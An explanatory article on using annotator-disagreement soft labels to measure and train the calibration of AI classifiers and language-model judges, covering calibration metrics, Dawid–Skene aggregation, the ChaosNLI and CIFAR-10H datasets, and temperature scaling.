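# Soft labels from disagreement as targets for testing and training the confidence of AI systems

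## Confidence, calibration and labels on which people disagree

Developers train and test machine-learning systems on data that people, called annotators, have labelled. A label is an annotator's answer for an item, such as "spam" for an email, "cat" for a photograph, or "the second reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. Most tests are designed as if each item had one right label. Annotators often disagree, and the usual practice is to take a vote and discard the minority answers. A soft label keeps them by expressing the reference answer as probabilities. Researchers use soft labels to test whether an AI system's confidence is meaningful, and sometimes to train that confidence.

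Suppose ten annotators label an item, and seven choose A and three choose B. A hard label gives one class a probability of 1. If the developer had asked only one of the ten, picked at random, the hard label would have had a 70% chance of being A and a 30% chance of being B. The voted label is the hard label chosen by the majority, so here it is A, the same as if all ten had agreed. The soft label gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3.

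A soft label is meant to describe the whole annotator pool, not just the people who voted. The shares of the pool that would give an item each label make up the human judgement distribution. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat every vote as an independent draw from this distribution, so the observed shares estimate it, and the estimate improves as votes accumulate. This assumption makes annotators interchangeable, which is a simplification. If every nurse in the pool would answer B and everybody else A, the soft label looks the same as if each person were wavering, even though no individual is in doubt.

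### Calibration, and how to score a probability

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is measured over many answers together. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

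The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers altogether. An invented system that answers 100 questions might produce these figures:

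| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.10. The system is overconfident in the top two rows and slightly underconfident in the last.

ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the analyst puts the edges of the bins. A system can also get an ECE near zero without its confidence varying from question to question. The system in the table got 73 of 100 right, so it would have an ECE of zero if it reported 73% confidence every time. The "correct" column also requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, and when people split seven to three on an item, only a vote can decide which it is.

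Scoring rules avoid the bins by giving each prediction a penalty of its own. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

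$$LS = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, meaning that the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability. For an event of true probability $p$, a forecast of $q$ has an expected Brier penalty of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical.

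Suppose the next annotator from the pool has a 0.7 chance of labeling an item A. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 and an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.61. A forecast of 0.9 raises these to 0.25 and 0.76. A forecast of 1, which is equivalent to the majority-vote label, has an expected Brier penalty of 0.30 and an infinite expected logarithmic penalty, because it gives zero probability to labels that three in ten annotators will choose. Under both rules, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true chance, though a target based on only a few votes adds its own error.

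### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster publishes a probability. A language model publishes text, and there are several ways to get a number out of it.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model computes for every candidate token, a word or piece of a word, before it picks the next one. If the answer is a single token such as "A", the probability of that token can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, the token probabilities are multiplied together, so the product shrinks with length, and researchers often correct for this. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*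 that several widely used commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities.

*Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes on request. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains the question, its answer, and the line "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", to be answered with a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, but the numbers cluster at a few values. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be sorted into positive and negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

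The *self-consistency share* estimates a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. The researcher puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the fraction of samples that give the same answer. If 14 of 20 samples are A, the share for A is 0.7. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines it this way and gives 20 samples as an example. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four, which takes four times the computation of a single answer and allows at most four distinct values. The share is calculated in the same way as a soft label, but from one model's repeated answers rather than the answers of different people.

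These figures can differ, even for the same model on the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them for the small model gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The self-consistency share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence did best at picking out answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, all of these differences are within the range of uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best. It does show why a claim that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete without saying which figure it refers to.

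There is little published evidence on the calibration of the major models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the finding that training on human feedback can damage calibration even as accuracy improves.

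### Judges, and what their confidence decides

A judge, also called a grader or autorater, is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because people cannot read everything that models write, so a judge's confidence matters for oversight.

A judge's confidence can determine which outputs people check. A team sets a threshold, accepts the verdicts above it, and sends the rest to human reviewers. If the judge is overconfident on contested items, those items go unreviewed. The threshold is also hard to adjust finely when the judge uses only a few distinct confidence values. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the same kind of rule on ordinary classification. On SST-2, setting aside the 23.6% of predictions with the lowest stated confidence left the remainder 97.9% accurate. To get past 98%, they had to set aside 39.7%, because the model used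 no confidence value in between. When they weighted the stated digits by their token probabilities, setting aside 28.1% was enough.

A judge's confidence can also decide how strongly a grade counts in training. In training from human preferences, a reward model scores replies and the language model learns to write replies that score highly. The common Bradley–Terry form ties the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two replies to a probability:

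$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85, and a probability of 0.95 to a gap of about 2.94. A grader that assigns a probability of 0.95 where people split seven to three therefore more than triples the reward gap between the two replies.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models scored the two replies in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which people agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. Language-model judges also consistently picked a winner where people had not agreed on one.

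### Why people disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when an annotator is tired, skims for keywords, or clicks through to get paid. Some comes from unclear instructions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where "Berlin" is a place or an organisation depending on a rule that the guidelines may omit. Sometimes the item itself is ambiguous. For example, whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text does not reveal. Even when the instructions and the item are clear, people sometimes disagree because their values or tastes differ. When Zhang and colleagues coded a sample of contested pairs by hand, the most frequent cause was the length of the reply, since some people want more detail than others. It was present in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other.

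Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, arrive at a similar list from 132 publications and ten interviews. They add a source of disagreement that matters more every year, which is annotators from the wrong population, such as an AI system answering a task meant to collect human preferences. (They reserve the word "ambiguity" for unclear instructions and call an item that lacks information "impossible". "Ambiguity" has a different sense here, defined below.) They keep the sources apart because the remedies differ. For example, retraining annotators helps with carelessness but doesn't fix a badly written guideline.

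A soft label does not show why annotators disagreed. If three of ten choose B, B gets 0.3 whether those three were not reading or read carefully and saw it differently. One way to tell is to ask the same annotators again some weeks later, since a considered opinion should be more stable than a slip. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

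Uncertainty about labels can be of two kinds. *Ambiguity*, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much one learns about the annotator pool. *Ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, is what more labels or more knowledge would remove. Suppose a developer polls the whole pool on the example item and finds that exactly 70% say A. She is no longer ignorant about the pool, but because of ambiguity she still cannot say what the next annotator drawn at random will answer. With only ten votes, she faces both kinds of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model might respond to ambiguity by declining to commit to an answer, but should respond to ignorance by looking something up or training further. Whether uncertainty counts as ambiguity or ignorance depends on what one holds fixed. A better guideline would settle the Berlin case, but it would do so by changing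 the question annotators are asked.

### Two datasets that recur

Most datasets have too few votes per item to estimate the distribution of human judgements well. Two exceptions appear often in this literature.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items are sentence pairs from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI. For each pair, annotators read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie and colleagues included only pairs with borderline agreement, where three of the original five annotators had backed the majority label. The remaining 1,532 items are the whole development set of another dataset, αNLI, including its easy items. They ask which of two events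 better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

In one SNLI pair, a person is gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." The majority label from the original five votes was "definitely correct", but a hundred new votes split evenly between "correct" and "neither". In another pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original majority label was "correct", but 93 of the hundred new votes were for "neither". The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

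Carelessness probably does not explain most of the remaining spread. Annotators had to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI parts failed, and one in ten of the items they then labeled was a hidden check. Because of how the pairs were selected, though, disagreement in these two parts of ChaosNLI is higher than it would be for ordinary sentence pairs. In a pilot on SNLI pairs where all five original annotators had agreed, the average entropy of the new votes (a measure of spread that is zero when everybody agrees) was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the pairs in the dataset.

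The CIFAR-10H dataset, described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), contains 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. Each image received between 47 and 63 judgements, with an average of 51. Participants sorted each image into one of ten classes, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. They saw an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The images are only 32 pixels square, which Peterson and colleagues considered an advantage because people make too few errors on sharp photographs to give a useful signal. Even so, as *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) observes, most of the images are unambiguous, so an average over CIFAR-10H mostly reflects easy cases.

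The datasets also differ in whether the items clearly have a true answer. A blurred CIFAR-10H image that could be a cat or a dog shows a real animal, and a sharper photograph would usually settle which it was. The parachutist example has no further detail to consult, and it is far from obvious that either "correct" or "neither" is the true answer.

### What confidence might match

Researchers disagree about what a system's confidence should represent. Some think it should track a single correct answer, so that about 70% of the answers a system gives at 70% confidence are right. Others think it should match the spread of human judgement. If people split seven to three in favour of A, the system should put 0.7 on A, even if it has no doubt about what people think. A third group wants ambiguity and ignorance reported as separate numbers, because 0.7 alone can mean either that people split in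 a well-understood way or that the system does not know the answer.

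## The view that confidence should track one correct answer

Some questions, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, have answers that anybody can check without asking what other people think. The share of people who give an answer to such a question is not the probability that it is true. Researchers who take correctness as the target want a system's confidence to match how often it is right, regardless of what other people would have said. Baan and colleagues point out that the usual definition of perfect calibration assumes this target. Developers also use it when they train a model's stated confidence on whether its answers were correct.

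### When most people are wrong

The most popular answer to a question can be wrong, as a well-known puzzle from psychology shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10.

Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, pooled 118 studies and found that 32% of about 41,000 participants answered correctly. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that 28.3% of 2,272 German-speaking volunteers answered the puzzle correctly and 68.1% said 10 cents.

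A soft label built from those volunteers would put 0.68 on 10 cents and 0.28 on 5 cents. A system that gave 5 cents a probability of 0.99 would have a Brier penalty of 0.0001 when scored against the arithmetic, but an expected penalty of 0.70 when scored against the answer of a randomly chosen volunteer. If it gave 5 cents a probability of 0.28 instead, the penalty would be 0.52 against the arithmetic and 0.20 against the volunteer. More votes would not help, because a hundred of them would estimate the shares more precisely and make it almost certain that 10 cents won the vote.

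The shares also depend on who answers, even though the correct price of the ball is the same for everyone. In Stieger and Reips's sample, people who had seen this kind of puzzle before had about twice the odds of solving it. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, the groups with more mathematical training mostly got it right.

Carelessness explains only part of the error rate. Meyer and Frederick gave people a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle with prices a hundred times higher, told them that the answer was $5, and asked them to enter the number 5. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), 23% still got it wrong. The post's author would have liked a version that paid for correct answers, since some participants may have been joking. But in data pooled by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, paying people did not improve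 their scores on the three-question test that includes this puzzle.

### Estimating a hidden answer from the votes

Researchers often need the right label for an item when they have no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it from annotators' labels alone. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has fixed error rates. Each annotator's rates are stored in a confusion matrix, where each row lists how often the annotator gives each possible answer to items with a particular true label. For example, a radiologist might catch nearly every tumour but also flag many healthy scans, and the matrix records these two tendencies separately.

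If researchers knew the true labels, they could work out the error rates, and the error rates would help them find the true labels. They know neither, so the procedure alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the current guesses to estimate the confusion matrices, and work out how common each label is.
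3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of every label on every item. Accurate annotators now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$ is

$$q_i(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j C^{(j)}_{m,\,\ell_{ij}}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the proportion of items with label $k$, $\ell_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer on item $i$, and $C^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is the chance that annotator $j$ answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. Step 2 then uses these probabilities as fractional counts:

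$$C^{(j)}_{k,\ell} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(k)\,[\ell_{ij}=\ell]}{\sum_i q_i(k)}$$

The square bracket equals 1 when annotator $j$ answered $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. An item with probability 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B counts as 0.8 of an A item and 0.2 of a B item. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds up the procedure by rounding each guess to a single label before the next round.

Suppose the procedure's final accuracy estimates are 0.9 for Ada and 0.6 for both Ben and Cleo, and that A and B are equally common. On one item, Ada says A, while Ben and Cleo say B.

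| Answer | Chance if A is true | Chance if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ada says A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ben says B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cleo says B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three together | 0.144 | 0.036 |

B wins the vote two to one, but these answers are four times as likely if A is true. The model therefore gives A a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

The pair 0.8 and 0.2 is also a soft label, but 0.8 is the chance that A is true, whereas the share of annotators who said A is 0.33. A developer could train a system on either number with the same code, and the data file would not show which kind of number it contained.

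The two kinds of soft label differ more as votes accumulate. In the earlier example, seven of ten annotators chose A. If each is right 70% of the time, the probability that A is true is about 0.97. With a hundred votes split 70 to 30, that probability is practically 1, while the share of votes for A is still 0.7. In Dawid and Skene's model, all uncertainty about the label is ignorance of the true answer, and enough votes from annotators with known error rates will remove it.

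Annotators' accuracy can be estimated without an answer key from how often they agree with each other. If the three annotators make mistakes independently, Ada agrees with Ben on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and with Cleo equally often, but Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 52%. These percentages fit accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. They fit accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 just as well, because swapping the true label on every item leaves the agreement unchanged.

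Researchers have to rule out the upside-down solution with an assumption or with outside evidence. Starting from the majority vote assumes that annotators are usually right. On a set of questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle, which most people get wrong, this would lead the procedure to rate the people who answered correctly as less accurate. *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts each annotator at a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined labels from two language models, used 400 human annotations as a starting point.

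The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. People who say 10 cents share a mistake, and language models share mistakes too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label items from ChaosNLI. By the researchers' measure of shared errors, the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. Treating all 32 votes as independent in Dawid and Skene's formula would give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. *BayesPath* (2026), which uses an AI system to read tissue slides from several views, weights repeated votes less, so that all the views of a slide together count as one vote. Even without labels, its procedure identified the system's main misreadings, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

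### Asking annotators for their reasons

When experts are available, adjudication is the practical way to look for one correct answer. Annotators who disagree explain their choices to each other and settle on a label, and the labels they abandon count as errors. One person with a good argument can overturn a majority. For example, if most annotators say the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, someone who points out that this makes the total $1.20 instead of $1.10 should win. But a confident annotator might also win with a bad argument, and the group must settle on one label even if two readings are reasonable.

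In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) changed the procedure so that annotators did not have to agree. They gave 500 of the MNLI sentence pairs in ChaosNLI to four annotators with training in computational linguistics. Each annotator chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The study counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it judged that their own explanation made sense.

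In one example, annotators read a text that gives the price of newspaper preprints as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the text gives no upper limit. One chose "correct" and one "incorrect", but both later rejected their own explanations. A soft label made from the first round would have given half its probability to these two withdrawn answers.

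| Labels kept | Explanations | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those the writer upheld | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three upheld | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Some of the rise in alpha is automatic, since removing unpopular labels leaves fewer to disagree about. Annotators also withdrew 129 of the 878 different labels they had given to items (15%), which is more informative than the rise. That figure comes from ChaosNLI's contested pairs, so it may not hold for ordinary data. Many items still had more than one label after both checks.

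Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested ways to find the errors without asking the people who made them. They ranked labels from most to least suspect and measured each ranking's average precision. A random order would score 14.7%. Ranking by the hundred ChaosNLI votes scored 32.5%, by the four annotators' first-round votes 40.8%, and by the other annotators' approval of the explanations 46.5%. They took this as a sign that a few trained people can detect errors better than a crowd. The comparison favours the trained group, though, because the errors were labels that those same four people had chosen and later withdrawn. GPT-4, which saw the explanations, scored 31.3%, about the same as the crowd. A successor, *EVADE* (2025), uses language models to generate and validate the explanations.

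Asking people to recheck their own work catches slips better than mistakes they firmly believe. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of Meyer and Frederick's online participants stuck with 10 cents after the researchers told them it was wrong. Under the VariErr definition, an answer is a legitimate variation if the person who gave it keeps defending it.

### Questions without a single answer

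The view is hard to defend when there is no fact beyond people's judgements. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous." One annotator might always call it offensive and another never, and both might stand by their answers later. Dawid and Skene's procedure would assign higher error rates to whichever annotator disagreed more often with the rest of the group. With enough votes, it would usually assign the majority's answer a probability close to 1, even though nobody had made a mistake.

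Some tasks fall in between. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the procedure to label video clips of people by how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated they were. There is a fact about how bored someone was, but the annotators had only the video. If a person hid their boredom well, combining more viewers' answers would not reveal it.

A question can also have more than one correct answer when its wording allows two readings. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", whose grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be what can talk. A model with one hidden label per item cannot represent two correct answers.

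To find out which assumption suits the VariErr data, Chew and colleagues wrote the label that annotator $i$ considers right for item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is a shared interpretation and $\delta_{ij}$ is a lasting personal difference. If everybody is aiming at the same truth, most of the variation in the second-round judgements should come from some items being harder than others. If people have their own truths, it should matter more who wrote an explanation and who judged it. On the scale of the statistical model, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items, and 0.48 between particular pairings of writer and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to one with individual truths.

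That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. Four people are very few for estimating how much judges vary, and the items mattered almost as much as the judges. A strict judge and a lenient one may also have the same answer in mind and differ only in how good an explanation they require. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

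Defenders of the single-answer view argue that people often disagree because the question is incomplete. Specifying in the guidelines whether "Berlin" counts as a place or an organisation, or asking whether the bird can talk, should remove much of the disagreement. Chew and colleagues also recommend clearer instructions where the data suggest one shared truth, but they did not test how much this helps. The argument is convincing for questions of fact, as long as the clearer question is still the one the developer needs answered. It is weaker for preferences. A guideline requiring annotators always to choose the shorter of two chatbot replies would end most arguments about length, but people who want detailed answers would still prefer the longer one.

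## The view that confidence should match the spread of human judgement

When a question has no answer beyond what people judge, a system's confidence should be matched to something other than correctness. Baan and colleagues propose the distribution of human judgements. They argue that a classifier that reports this distribution exactly for every item should count as perfectly calibrated. This requirement is hard to reject, but the usual test of calibration does not meet it.

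If annotators split seven to three on each of ten items, a predictor that reports these shares gives the majority label a confidence of 0.7 each time. The majority label is also the reference answer, so all ten predictions count as correct. With an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 1, the predictor has an ECE of 0.3 and looks badly underconfident. To get an ECE of zero, it would have to report 1 on all ten items, and its output would no longer show the disagreement.

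Baan and colleagues showed the same effect on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A predictor that reported the exact share of the hundred votes each label received had an ECE of 0.25. By ECE, it was worse calibrated than RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained on SNLI, which scored 0.14 even though it picked the majority label only 74% of the time. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03.

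Baan and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), which they read as assuming one right label per item. But Guo and colleagues treat the label as a random variable, so under their definition the same item can have different labels on different draws. The problem comes from marking answers against the vote. If the researcher instead marks each of the ten answers against one randomly chosen annotator, the predictor should be right about seven times in ten, which makes it calibrated at 0.7.

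In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE but draw each item's label at random from its vote shares. They compute the ECE for 100 such draws and average the results. This sampled-label ECE is close to zero for a predictor that reports the exact shares. Like ordinary ECE, it can also be close to zero for a predictor that reports the wrong shares for individual items. For example, on a test with equal numbers of unanimous items and seven-to-three items, a predictor that always gave the majority label 0.85 would score close to zero.

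### Comparing a prediction with people, item by item

Baan and colleagues therefore compare each prediction with the votes on the same item, using three measures:

- The entropy error (EntCE) is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more certain than people are.
- The ranking score (RankCS) is the fraction of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do.
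- The distribution error (DistCE) is the total variation distance between the prediction and the vote shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\big|f_k(x) - \bar{\pi}_k(x)\big|$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the model's probability for label $k$ on item $x$, and $\bar{\pi}_k(x)$ is that label's share of the votes. DistCE is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no label in common. (Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, which it is not when the target is a single vote.)

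Suppose that 70 of a hundred annotators say a statement is correct, 20 say neither, and 10 say incorrect. Three possible predictions would score as follows:

| Prediction | EntCE | Same order as the votes | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.42 | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0 | no | 0.50 |

The prediction in the last row has the right amount of doubt, but about the wrong label, and EntCE does not detect this error. The ranking score does not detect the overconfidence in the middle row. DistCE detects both errors.

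On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four fifths but only moved its mean DistCE from 0.26 to 0.22. This is partly because the scaled model's confidence was about right on average but poorly matched to individual items. Its accuracy of 0.74 and ECE of 0.03 put its average confidence between 0.71 and 0.77, and the annotators' average majority share was 0.75. Scaling removed some very large errors, but also some predictions that had matched people almost exactly. The mean entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

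Baan and colleagues estimated how low the error could realistically go by drawing 20 of the hundred votes on each item and treating the share for each label as a prediction. Two such samples had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa's errors extended much higher, with or without scaling. The comparison favours the samples because the 20 votes are among the hundred they are scored against, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

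Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves. This leaves open whether a temperature fitted to the human votes would have brought the model's confidence closer to the spread of human judgement.

### Temperature scaling, and why voted labels set it too low

A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by one number $T$:

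$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues introduced the method after finding that modern neural networks were much more overconfident than those of a decade earlier. One reason is that even after a network classifies nearly all its training items correctly, it can keep reducing its logarithmic penalty by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues found that a single temperature corrected most of the overconfidence on most of their datasets.

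Developers choose $T$ by minimising the logarithmic penalty on labelled items kept out of training. Tao and colleagues analyse what happens when these labels come from a vote. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 in favour of A on a group of items, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 on each.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Penalty against the voted label | Penalty against the soft label |
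|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The penalty against the soft label is lowest at a temperature of about 2.6, where the model's probability equals the annotators' share, but the penalty against the voted label keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Items that the model gets wrong raise the final temperature, since lower confidence reduces the penalty for those mistakes. The final temperature is a compromise between these effects, and the contested items still make it lower than it would otherwise be.

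Tao and colleagues state this as a proposition about a group of items that all have the same voted label, chosen by the same share $q$ of annotators. They assume that the model already gives this label a probability above $q$ on every item. Under these assumptions, the voted labels lead to a lower temperature than the soft labels do.

The result in fact needs weaker assumptions, as subtracting one average penalty from the other shows:

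$$L_{\text{soft}}(T) - L_{\text{voted}}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(z_{i,y_i^*} - \sum_k \bar{\pi}_{ik}\,z_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $y_i^*$ is the voted label of item $i$. The bracket is the logit of the voted label minus the vote-weighted average logit. It is positive whenever the model ranks the voted label first and some annotators chose a label that it ranks lower. If the brackets are positive on average, the difference shrinks as $T$ rises. The soft-label penalty is therefore still falling at the temperature that is best for the voted labels, and it reaches its minimum at a higher temperature. This argument requires no assumption about $q$.

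Tao and colleagues showed the effect on an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. Annotators agree completely on the two outer clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one. A small network trained on the voted labels had a voted-label ECE of 3.25% and a sampled-label ECE of 6.26%. Temperature scaling on voted labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. The voted-label ECE fell to 1.11%, but the sampled-label ECE rose to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result. A network that is almost certain about the middle cluster is about 30 percentage points too confident there, which would average out to 10% across the dataset if the three clusters were the same size.

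In their other proposition, Tao and colleagues state that this error is larger on items where people disagree more. They assume that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the votes rises, and that the model's confidence is roughly unrelated to that entropy. The conclusion follows almost directly, because the majority's share falls while confidence stays about the same. The assumption about confidence is doubtful, since a reasonable model should be less sure of contested items. Tao and colleagues reply that the result would hold even more strongly if confidence tended to rise with entropy, but that is the opposite case. If confidence falls along with the majority's share, the error may not grow at all. For the models they tested, however, the error after ordinary temperature scaling did rise steadily with the entropy of the votes on both CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI.

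### Fitting the correction to the votes

The simplest remedy is to keep temperature scaling and replace each voted label with the vote shares. If a developer has no shares, Tao and colleagues suggest using one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each item. This works because the expected penalty against a random vote is the same as the penalty against the shares. Any one vote is a poor guide to its item, but the temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of items, so the noise mostly cancels. (Checking the prediction for a particular item takes many more votes.)

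A more flexible correction, Dirichlet-Soft, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each label. It is also fitted to the vote shares, but with ten labels it has 110 numbers to fit instead of one. Unlike a temperature, it can adjust some labels more than others and change which label gets the highest probability.

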